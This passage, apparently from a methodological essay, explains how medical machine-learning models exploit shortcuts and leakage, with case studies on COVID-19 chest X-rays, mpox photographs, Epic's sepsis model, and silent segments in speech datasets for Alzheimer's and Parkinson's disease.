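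Most of the X-ray studies that Roberts and colleagues examined sorted patients into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. Vega (2021), in *From Hume to Wuhan*, points out that the signs of COVID-19 on an X-ray overlap with those of other viral infections, and that a patient can have COVID-19 and tuberculosis at once. A model limited to one answer from a short list will assign one even to a patient whose disease was absent from its training data. Separating COVID-19 from healthy lungs is also much easier than a doctor's task of working out what is wrong with a patient who is already coughing.

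Roberts and colleagues searched for papers released between January and early October 2020, found 415 relevant ones, and kept 61 that described their methods well enough to assess. They judged none of the 61 models fit for potential clinical use. (The journal version of *Common pitfalls and recommendations* counts 62 studies and reaches the same verdict.) The choice of patients carried a high risk of bias in 45 of the 61 papers and an unclear risk in another 10.

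Only 13 of the studies used an external test, and one of those inadvertently tested its model on its own training images, because the "external" dataset contained both of the datasets used for training. Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from older datasets and released under a new name. One Kaggle collection combined three datasets, one of which already included another of the three.

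### What the networks learned

DeGrave and colleagues trained a type of network common in the published studies. Its AUROC was 0.992 on held-out images from the same two sources but 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. They describe this as losing half of the model's predictive performance, which is roughly true of its margin over chance (an AUROC of 0.5), which fell from 0.49 to 0.26.

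A fall like this might have a cause other than shortcuts. The published images probably showed obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some patients who test positive have clear lungs. The team therefore counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Simpler models, which might have been less able to learn shortcuts, did no better.

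To see what the network used, the team made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the prediction. Their method gradually blends a comparison image into the patient's X-ray and adds up how strongly each pixel moves the prediction as the image changes. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope. Others highlighted side markers, the corners of the image, the outline of the heart, or the diaphragm, which was the only region highlighted in one positive X-ray. Radiologists do not routinely use these regions to look for COVID-19, but the regions vary with the patient's position and the projection.

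Saliency maps can mislead, so the team also trained a pair of networks to edit the X-rays. One turned negative images into convincing positives, and the other did the reverse. Each was trained to produce images that a further network couldn't distinguish from real ones. Converting an image there and back also had to restore the original, which discouraged needless changes. The edited X-rays had cloudier or clearer lungs, so the real signs of disease were available for a network to learn. But the editing networks also frequently added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The original classifier's diagnosis reliably changed when it was given the edited images. This shows that the edits covered most of what the classifier relied on, but not how much each edit contributed.

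In the marker-swapping experiment, the team exchanged the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and changed nothing else. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image (a change in log odds of −5.63) and rose about a million-fold for the negative one (13.85). An increase of that size would turn a one-in-a-million chance into a roughly even one. For comparison, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and by the paper's formula for its p-values, only four raised the negative image's score as much.

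The team had also noticed that shoulders sat higher in the frame in the positive images. When they moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they don't measure how often a marker or shoulder position decided the diagnosis. But the edits show that a medically meaningless change could greatly alter the prediction, which neither the saliency maps nor the drop in AUROC could establish alone.

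### Data from a single region

DeGrave and colleagues expected that taking both groups from the same place would help, and built a second dataset entirely from the Valencia region. Its 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals in the regional system, and its 96,270 negative images came from one hospital there. A single research team had published both collections.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, used the same two Spanish collections, with only pneumonia patients as negatives. They also trained a model on COVID-19 patients from Hannover, Germany, and pneumonia patients from the NIH. Before training, they automatically cropped each image to the area around the lungs to remove the letters, dates and arrows near the edges.

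| Study | Source of positives | Source of negatives | AUROC, held-out test | AUROC, external test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGrave and colleagues | Papers and websites | NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| DeGrave and colleagues | Valencia region | Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Hannover | NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Valencia region | Valencia region | 0.96 | 0.63 |

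The single-region models also failed. Ben Ahmed and colleagues found some benefit from using one region, since 0.63 is better than guessing, while 0.38 suggests that the model relied on cues that indicated the wrong diagnosis at the new sites. DeGrave and colleagues found no benefit. Because both studies used the same Spanish collections, they provide only one example of a regional dataset failing and cannot show how often others would.

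The likely explanation is that X-rays from "the same region" could still differ in many ways. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods, between which equipment and procedures may have changed. Ben Ahmed and colleagues remark that a radiologist, too, would find it easier to sort such films by year than by looking at the lungs. Pre-pandemic X-rays are appealing as a comparison group because none of the patients can have had COVID-19, but if all the negatives are old and all the positives new, a model can use anything that changed in between to tell them apart.

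### A shortcut that exists at both sites

External tests exposed the failures above, but they can miss a shortcut that also works at the new site, such as the chest tubes that accompany collapsed lungs. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray projection at hospitals they had not trained on, and that the difference in patient positioning existed in both of the study's datasets.

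A classifier could score fairly well on an external test using the projection alone. In the Valencia dataset, 58.1% of the positive images were AP views, compared with 4.7% of the negatives. A rule that labeled every AP view positive and every PA view negative would correctly classify 58.1% of the positives and 95.3% of the negatives, for an AUROC of about 0.77. The network trained on papers and NIH images scored 0.76 on the same dataset. This doesn't prove that the network used the projection, which would have required a similar link between projection and diagnosis in its training data. But the score isn't evidence that the network detected signs of disease in the lungs.

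DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the model's performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They measured the half of the performance that disappeared, but inferred that shared shortcuts could explain some of the rest, since they didn't calculate how much each shortcut contributed to the remaining score. Ben Ahmed and colleagues' results are similarly ambiguous. Their model trained on Spanish positives correctly identified 88% of the COVID-19 patients from a hospital in Arkansas, while the one trained on German positives identified 68%. They suspect that the Spanish and Arkansas data share confounders, but the Spanish model may instead have learned more about the disease.

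### How much would expertise have prevented?

A radiologist looking through the images for ten minutes would have noticed some of these faults, such as the children, the arrows and the cropped figures. Removing these would have improved many of the 2020 studies, including the 16 that used the Kermany X-rays of children.

The imbalance in projections is harder to notice. A radiologist can often recognise an AP view, but counting them in each group requires metadata, the information stored with an image about how and when it was taken. Hospitals keep X-rays in a format called DICOM, which can record the projection, the scanner and its settings. Many public datasets instead contained JPEG or PNG files, which had lost this information and some image quality. An engineer with the original files could have counted the projections in each group in minutes, but may not have known to do so.

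Experts also missed some problems. DeGrave and Janizek were both training as doctors while completing their doctorates, according to their computer science department, the Allen School (2021), yet they expected the single-region dataset to be safer than it was. Ben Ahmed and colleagues, whose team included members of hospital departments, made the same prediction and acknowledge that their own earlier work used the flawed public sources. According to DeGrave and colleagues, radiologists were among those reporting accurate COVID-19 detectors.

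In the review by Roberts and colleagues, 29 of the 61 studies used only private data, mostly from hospitals in China, so their teams presumably had some contact with clinicians. Only six of the 61 had a low risk of bias in their choice of patients, so at least 23 of the 29 had a high or unclear risk. An "unclear" rating may only mean that a paper described its patients badly, and a doctor named on a paper may not have chosen the comparison group. Still, these figures suggest that adding a radiologist to each team would not have been enough.

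The models probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was likely rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Monkeypox

Two years later, in June 2022, Ahsan and colleagues released a dataset of skin photographs during an outbreak of mpox (then called monkeypox), naming Cohen's COVID-19 repository as their inspiration. Vega, Schneider and Satagopam (2023) report in *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* that it had 43 images labelled mpox, 47 chickenpox, 17 measles and 54 normal, all found through Google. Some were stock photographs, and nothing established that the people in them had the disease named in the label. Ahsan and colleagues wrote that "expert doctors"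 had analysed their data collection, but did not say what the doctors had checked or how.

Vega and colleagues covered the visible rashes and blisters with rectangles and trained the same kind of network again. The original model distinguished mpox from chickenpox with 97% accuracy, and mpox from everything else with 88%. With the lesions covered, accuracy was 94% and 91%. The rectangles could still indicate where the lesions were and how much skin they covered, and small differences mean little with so few images. But because the network did about as well with the rash covered, we cannot assume that the original model had learned what the rash looks like.

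By then other researchers had built on the dataset, and some had published their work in peer-reviewed journals. One of those articles presented as fact that experts had verified the images, a claim that a preprint had made only vaguely. Cohen had meanwhile added a request to his own repository: "please do not claim diagnostic performance of a model without a clinical study".

The practice continued on a larger scale. *Use of AI in Identification of Sexually Transmitted Infections and Anogenital Dermatoses* (Soe, Kusnandar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 140 studies published up to April 2024, 110 of them on mpox. The mpox models had an average accuracy of 93%. But only 17 of the 140 studies confirmed the diagnoses in their images by laboratory tests or a clinician's review, and only eight tested a model on external or newly collected images. In the three most popular public mpox datasets,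 84 of 1,155 images were duplicates.

The comparison groups were again poorly chosen. Most of the mpox studies compared mpox with only a few other diseases, and these were mostly not the ones a doctor in a sexual health clinic might need to distinguish from it, such as herpes or syphilis. The usual comparisons were chickenpox and measles, which are mainly childhood diseases, so a model may again be able to separate children from adults.

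More recent papers address part of the problem. A second version of one popular collection, the Mpox Skin Lesion Dataset, contains 755 images of 541 patients, and *Multi-Classification of Skin Lesion Images Including Mpox Disease*, from February 2025, says dermatologists approved all of them. That makes wrong labels less likely, but the images still came from the web, so the disease may correlate with the kind of website, camera or patient.

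The first version, with 228 images, is still in use. *Can deep learning technology really recognize Mpox?* (August 2025) selects it partly because Kaggle is "widely recognized for its high credibility". *Deep Learning-Based Mpox Skin Lesion Detection and Real-Time Monitoring* (October 2025) uses another public Kaggle collection as its external test. Both that collection and the training data are among the three in which Soe and colleagues found duplicates, so the test may not be fully independent of the training data. *Few-Shot Learning Pipeline for Monkeypox Skin Disease Classification Using CNN Feature Extractors* (2026) uses the same collections, though it acknowledges that they come mainly from the web and cover too few skin tones.

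Better photographs exist, but there are few of them. *Mpox lesion counting with semantic and instance segmentation methods* uses 66 photographs of 18 consenting patients with laboratory-confirmed mpox at a hospital in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. All 18 had very dark skin. The photographs are suitable for their purpose of counting lesions on people known to be ill. But if someone used them as the positive cases in a diagnostic dataset and took the negative cases from European clinics, skin colour would predict the disease. That would repeat the mistake made with COVID-19 chest X-rays in 2020, even though the labels would be correct.

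### Rules for choosing sources and controls

The safest comparison group consists of patients who entered the dataset in the same way as the positive cases. For COVID-19, that would mean including everyone a hospital X-rayed on suspicion of the disease over the same few weeks, then using laboratory tests to divide them into positives and negatives. A model could not then use the hospital or the date to tell the groups apart. Such a dataset would be far smaller than 112,120 images, but most of those negatives added little anyway, with only 408 positives to compare them with. Projection could still differ between the groups, because sicker patients would have more AP views and might be more likely to have COVID-19. Engineers can match the two groups on projection or report the AUROC separately for each view.

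If a project needs several sources, each should supply both positive and negative cases, in similar proportions where possible. Without that overlap, it is nearly impossible to correct for differences between sources statistically. For example, some methods train a model to discard any information that reveals an image's source. If every positive case comes from one source and every negative case from another, the diagnosis also reveals the source, so the model must discard it too.

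Before training, engineers should trace each image to its hospital and patient, using original files where possible, and remove duplicates. They can then tabulate age, sex, projection, scanner and date separately for positives and negatives, and show a radiologist the table and a few randomly chosen images from each group. The radiologist can say which differences matter. Datasets that have lost this information are a poor basis for a diagnostic model, even if many papers have used them.

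An external test is most informative when the engineers choose a site for how it differs from the source of the training data. A hospital that takes AP views of nearly everyone would have exposed a model that relied on the projection, but one with practices like Valencia's might not have. X-rays from before the pandemic are also useful, provided the model didn't train on similar ones, because every COVID-19 diagnosis in a film from 2018 is a false positive.

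Early in an outbreak, data that meets these conditions may not exist. Teams can still share the images they have and use them to develop software, but they have no basis yet for telling a hospital that the model can diagnose patients.

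## Choosing variables and outcomes: when the record contains an expert's judgement

The variables in a dataset can reveal the outcome even when all the patients come from one hospital over the same few weeks. Much of a medical record consists of what doctors and nurses concluded and did. A prescription shows that somebody made a diagnosis, and an urgent blood test often shows that somebody was worried. A variable can therefore predict an outcome well because an expert has already recognised the problem or begun to treat it.

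The simplest form of this is leakage, where a model uses information that would not legitimately be available in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a study that predicted high blood pressure using, among other things, whether the patient took drugs for it. A new patient would not yet have a prescription, and if a patient does have one, a doctor has already made the diagnosis, so the prediction is trivial.

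A practical test is whether a variable's value would exist, unchanged, at the moment of prediction. A discharge code fails this test because staff assign it after the patient leaves. Other values may change after the prediction, because hospitals correct and complete their records later, so the final database may differ from what a doctor could see at the time. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that hours can pass between taking a sample and seeing the result. If a nurse draws blood at 9:00 and the laboratory reports at 11:00, a prediction made at 10:00 cannot use the result. An engineer who sees only one time in the table may not know whether it is when the blood was drawn or when the result was reported, but a nurse on the ward could say.

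### Leakage across the sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers, covering 17 fields, that documented errors in their own field's use of machine learning. All 22 reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. This count is a minimum and not a rate, because the search was not systematic and most of the 22 papers did not check code. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, and their definition is broad enough to include shortcuts such as the hospital differences in the pneumonia study.

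| Type of leakage | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Reading the code |
| Processing training and test data together | Reading the code |
| Choosing features with the help of the test data | Reading the code |
| Duplicates in both sets | A search for duplicates |
| Features that are not legitimate for the task | Subject knowledge |
| Test data from before the training data | Checking dates |
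| Related examples in both sets | Often subject knowledge, for example of protein families |
| Test data unlike the cases of interest | Subject knowledge, for example of which autism cases are hard to diagnose |

Kapoor and Narayanan say explicitly that judging whether a feature is legitimate requires domain knowledge, so they don't divide this type further. The other entries in the right-hand column are inferences from their examples. If those inferences are right, a careful engineer could find most types without an expert's help.

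Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study, on predicting civil war, supports the same conclusion. They found 12 papers with complete code and data, and four of them contained errors. These were the only four that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression, a much older method based on a weighted sum of the variables. In three of them, the researchers had filled in missing values incorrectly. Only the fourth used illegitimate features, which were stand-ins for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage of the complex models disappeared or, in one paper, shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUROC. All four papers had appeared in leading journals of political science and international relations, whose reviewers presumably knew more about civil wars than about methods for filling in missing values.

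Subject knowledge was more useful in a dispute over cancer and microbes. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched for microbial DNA and RNA in 18,116 samples from patients with 33 types of cancer. Their models could distinguish many of the cancers using only the microbial data, which raised hopes of a blood test.

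Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reported two faults. First, some of the reference genomes for microbes contained human DNA, so the software had counted millions of human fragments as bacterial. Second, a processing step meant to remove technical differences between samples had given each tumour type its own distinctive values, even for microbes that the software had not detected. For example, if a microbe has a count of zero in every sample, and processing turns that zero into 2.1 for one cancer and 2.4 for another, a model can separate the two cancers perfectly using a microbe that the software detected in neither. A held-out test won't reveal this if the test samples went through the same processing.

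One of the top-ranked features for adrenal cancer was a genus of viruses known from shrimp. A microbiologist who read the list would have had good reason to check the raw counts. The odd name alone was weak evidence of an error, because sequencing does turn up unexpected organisms. Comparing the raw and processed values gave much stronger evidence. But the original team included microbiome specialists, so it had the necessary knowledge from the start.

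The team defended its findings in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), reporting that models trained on uncorrected data from one batch at a time did about as well, and that differences between cancers remained after stricter removal of human DNA. *Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in June 2024, after a further peer review found that some of its conclusions no longer had support. Tumours may still differ in their microbes, but the retracted models are not evidence that they do.

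### Asthma and pneumonia

A variable can pass the test for leakage and still be dangerous to use. A patient's history of asthma, for example, passes because it is known on arrival at hospital and doesn't change afterwards.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system had produced readable rules from the same data, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The correlation was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The researchers decided against using the neural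 network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die under ordinary care, but the hospital sends them to intensive care, where only 5% die. A model trained on these records will correctly predict that patients with asthma have half the risk of the others. If the hospital then uses the model to decide who can go home, it will deny patients with asthma the intensive care that kept their risk low, and their death rate will rise to 20% or more. Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal the problem, nor would testing it at another hospital that also sends such patients to intensive care.

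Caruana and colleagues then trained a readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients and 46 variables. Its prediction has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where p is the probability of death, β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one variable and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a selected pair of variables. A doctor can look at every curve separately, and the engineers can remove or redraw one that makes no medical sense. The model's AUROC was about 0.86, slightly better than the opaque models in the comparison. Its curves showed the asthma effect again, along with lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who may also have received faster or more intensive treatment.

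Readable models help only if a reader notices that something is wrong. Suppose intensive care had reduced deaths among the asthma patients to 10% instead of 5%. Their risk would then equal everyone else's and the asthma curve would be flat. A doctor could easily overlook a flat curve, although sending these patients home would be just as dangerous.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment improves survival, so hospitals want an alarm that goes off before staff notice the condition. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, supplies a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals have used. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour.

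*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

AUROC also doesn't measure whether an alarm comes before or after doctors have acted. In a hypothetical case, a doctor suspects an infection at 10:20 and orders a blood culture and a lactate test, which helps show how severe sepsis is. The orders enter the record, the model's score rises, and the alarm goes off at 10:40. The patient meets the official criteria for sepsis at 12:00. An evaluation that compares the alarm with the official time will count this as 80 minutes of warning, even though the doctor suspected the infection 20 minutes before the alarm. The orders are not leakage, because they were already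 in the record when the model made its prediction.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the team counted every score up to discharge, the first version of the model had an AUROC of 0.87 and caught 79% of sepsis cases at the hospital's alarm threshold. With only the scores from before the criteria were met, these figures fell to 0.62 and 38%, and with only those from before the first of these orders, they fell to 0.47 and 20%.

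The AUROC of 0.47 does not prove that the model was worse than guessing, because patients with sepsis had less time to reach a high score. Kamran and colleagues gave each patient the highest score reached before the cut-off, which came early for patients with sepsis. They met the sepsis criteria after a median of 5 hours, while the other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours. If scores were random numbers drawn once an hour, a patient with 5 scores would have a higher maximum than a patient with 86 in only 5 of 91 comparisons, for an AUROC of about 0.05. Real scores change slowly, so the effect is much smaller, but it also lowers the AUROC. (Kamran and colleagues also ran analyses that adjusted for the amount of data.) Even so, the model was of little use to doctors before they suspected sepsis, since it had caught only one case in five by then.

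A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's, a trade publication, that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients. One before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts. But it identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 198,494 visits in a fifth health system, without showing the scores to staff.

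| Study | Version | AUROC before sepsis onset | AUROC before clinicians' orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues, Michigan | 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Wong and colleagues, Michigan | 2 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Wong and colleagues, Oregon | 2 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Wong and colleagues, Emory | 2 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Wong and colleagues, MetroHealth | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | 2 | 0.89 | 0.75 (before a lactate order) |

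The results from the four hospital systems are good evidence that the second version doesn't merely follow the doctors. Among the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the system. But the alarms were live, so staff may have ordered tests because of them, and those orders help determine who counts as having sepsis. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

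Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem, but their results are harder to interpret. They found no drop in performance when they excluded scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order. However, the definition of sepsis used in their table set onset at the first culture or antibiotic, so there was almost nothing to exclude. Excluding scores from after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, but Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not degrade significantly. Precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the cut-off changed the mix of patients, so the drop in AUROC may have more than one cause.

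Most of a model's alarms can be wrong even when its AUROC is good. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26% of flagged patients in the four systems had sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately, which is how ward staff see the scores as they arrive.

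### Choosing the outcome

Experts' judgements enter the outcome as well as the inputs. Epic used billing codes to define sepsis for the first version of its model. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, who led the 2021 test, called this definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Dutta and colleagues applied three alternative definitions to the same 198,494 visits and counted 5,832 cases of sepsis by Sepsis-3 (a definition common in research), 3,881 by a federal surveillance definition and 2,366 by one based on a federal quality measure. The same model's AUROC under these definitions was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively.

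Under the version of Sepsis-3 that Wong and colleagues used in 2026, a patient counts as infected only if staff took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everybody missed therefore counts as healthy. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors recognise and treat 80 of them. A model that only repeats the doctors' suspicions will flag those 80 and get a perfect score. A better model that flags all 100 will appear to have raised 20 false alarms, even though those are the patients it could have helped most.

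The recorded time of onset can also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model could warn of "sepsis" several hours before the recorded onset and still be later than a competent doctor. Sepsis is easier to recognise in a written case than on a busy ward, so the real gap may be smaller. But an engineer cannot detect this gap from a downloaded table with a column called "sepsis onset".

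### Is clinical judgement a shortcut?

Yang and colleagues argue that the usual checks cannot settle whether a model would help before doctors have recognised a problem. They separate the warning time into two parts:

t_E − t_AI = (t_r − t_AI) + (t_E − t_r),

where t_E is the recorded time of the event, t_AI the time of the alarm, and t_r the first sign in the record that clinicians had recognised the problem. For the invented patient, this gives 80 = −20 + 100 minutes. The whole of the apparent warning comes from the delay between the doctor's suspicion and the official onset.

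They then construct an extreme case in which a doctor suspects every patient who will develop the disease and nobody else, and orders a test for each one. The model raises an alarm whenever the doctor orders the test. Its AUROC is 1.0, its alarms can come arbitrarily long before the recorded event, and it uses no information from the future. But every alarm comes after the doctor has acted. External validation at a hospital with equally good doctors would give the same result.

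The example is valid, and it proves that no AUROC, however high, can show on its own that a model recognises a condition before doctors do. It does not show how often real models merely follow the doctors. That seems to vary, since one version of Epic's model performed poorly before the first order and the other performed well. Yang and colleagues accept this, and recommend measuring each model's performance before such a sign of recognition instead of assuming that the model only follows the doctors.

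That measurement is imperfect because the first order only approximates when suspicion began. A worried nurse may take a patient's temperature more often long before anyone orders a culture, and the extra readings can help the model. The measurement then overstates how well the model predicts before anyone is suspicious. Some hospitals order lactate tests routinely, so a cut-off at the first order can discard useful predictions made after that order but before anyone was suspicious. Repeating the analysis with several signs of suspicion helps, provided somebody at the hospital can explain which orders are routine.

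Yang and colleagues want independent experts to review the records when a study makes the stronger claim that a model detected a change in the patient before the staff did. For a patient three days out from pancreatic surgery, for example, reviewers would see only the observations and results available by 6:00 that morning and judge whether the patient was recovering as expected, without knowing what happened next. This would avoid defining the outcome by the doctors' own actions. It would also take a lot of specialists' time, and they have not tried it on patient data, so there is no estimate yet of how well reviewers would agree.

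### When to use the experts' judgement

Sometimes clinicians' behaviour is a good signal. Suppose a hospital manager wants to know at 6 p.m. how many patients will need intensive care overnight. The manager isn't trying to recognise illness before the doctors do, and the doctors' orders are already in the record, so leaving them out would only make the forecast worse. Clinicians' actions can carry a lot of information. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models using only administrative data and the care team's activity performed nearly as well as published models that used full records.

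Asthma can be a legitimate variable for the same reason. Pneumonia patients with asthma are at lower risk of dying under current care, so the variable helps a manager who wants to forecast deaths under that care. It becomes harmful when the hospital uses the forecast to decide who receives that care.

Even a legitimate signal depends on testing habits staying the same. If the hospital starts ordering a lactate test for every new patient, the order will stop indicating concern, and the forecast will be wrong until the engineers retrain the model. Another hospital may test less often because it has fewer staff, and a model that relies on the test will be less reliable there, even though those staff need more help. A doctor may also count the same evidence twice. She orders a test because of a vague worry, the order raises the score, and she takes the higher score as independent confirmation.

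Engineers building an early alarm can start from information that staff collect whether or not they are worried about a patient. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. In *Creating strong predictive models in oncology*, Gensheimer (2026) recommends simple models restricted to variables with known biological validity or an established clinical use. His example is Mirels' score, which uses the size, site and appearance of a tumour and the patient's pain to estimate the risk that a bone will break. It predicts only modestly well, but doctors can see why each of its four variables is included.

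## Testing a dataset and a model for shortcuts

Even carefully chosen sources and variables leave correlations that nobody foresaw, so engineers have to look for them. Testing the dataset can show that a shortcut is available, and testing the trained model can show whether the model relies on one. The tests below are ordered roughly from the quickest, which takes minutes, to those that require training several extra models.

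### Predicting the label from metadata

Engineers train a simple model to predict the label from each case's metadata, such as age, sex, hospital, scanner and date, without the image or recording itself. Zech and colleagues did something similar when they ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate. Shortcuts are a concern if metadata that should be irrelevant predicts the label well, or if the full model scores little better than the simple one.

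*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) tried this on PadChest, a large collection of chest X-rays from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. A logistic regression given only the patient's year of birth, sex and X-ray projection reached an AUROC of 0.77 for an enlarged heart, 0.72 for fluid around the lungs (effusion), 0.71 for partial collapse of lung tissue (atelectasis), 0.70 for air between the lung and the chest wall (pneumothorax) and 0.60 for pneumonia. A score of 0.77 for enlarged hearts would therefore not show that a neural network had learned anything from the heart.

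A high score here isn't always a fault, because older people do have more heart disease. In *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) recommend that if age, gender or accent predicts a diagnosis, a model that uses only those facts should be the baseline for a model that uses speech. A domain expert has to say which facts are acceptable. A cardiologist might accept the patient's age but not the make of the scanner.

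*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and Harrigian, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool that automates this kind of check. It rates each recorded attribute by its utility, roughly how much it reveals about the label, and its detectability, roughly how easily a model could recover it from the input. Both matter, because even a large difference in disease rates between two hospitals offers no shortcut if a model can't tell their images apart. But no analysis of metadata can find a shortcut based on an attribute that nobody recorded, and most datasets don't record whether a patient had a chest drain or whether a microphone hummed.

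### Hiding the part that should matter

Engineers can test images and recordings without metadata by removing the part that should reveal the label and training a model on the rest. If the model still predicts the label, the rest contains a clue. Vega and colleagues did this by covering the rash in photographs of mpox.

One way to test a speech dataset for shortcuts is to give a model only the silent parts of the recordings. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.) They used the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection for this task, in which people with and without the disease describe a picture. A network given only the silent parts identified Alzheimer's disease with 98.9% accuracy, slightly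 better than the 97.2% it reached on whole recordings. The team also trained a network on the participants' voices and tested it on the interviewers' voices, and it still identified the participant's diagnosis correctly 83.1% of the time.

The team repeated both experiments on Mandarin recordings from a Shanghai hospital. The network scored 57.3% on silence, close to guessing, and 64.1% on interviewers' voices. These results show that the method doesn't produce high scores on its own. The Pitt results probably arose because background noise differed between the two groups of recordings. Google Scholar listed 543 papers citing the Pitt corpus at the time.

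Someone who knows the disease has to confirm that the remaining part is uninformative. Long pauses can be a symptom of Alzheimer's disease, so a model might use them legitimately. Liu and colleagues removed the information about how long each pause lasted by joining all the silences in a recording and using only the first 35 seconds.

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) extended the test to other clinical collections. The table shows their results for one of three ways of representing the sound. The weighted F1 score combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1.0 is perfect.

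| Dataset | Condition | Speakers | F1, whole recording | F1, silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (slurred speech) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence frequently does as well as the full audio, but the evidence is uneven. In DAIC-WOZ, 76% of the participants were not depressed, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. Silence may match speech there because the models learned little from either. TORGO has only 15 speakers and the team kept 20% for testing, so the 0.90 rests on about three people. The NeuroVoz result is more troubling. Its creators reported using the same equipment and surroundings for everyone, yet silence scored between 0.65 and 0.71 across the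 three representations, when guessing would give about 0.5. (A program chose the silent parts, so some breaths or faint speech may have remained.)

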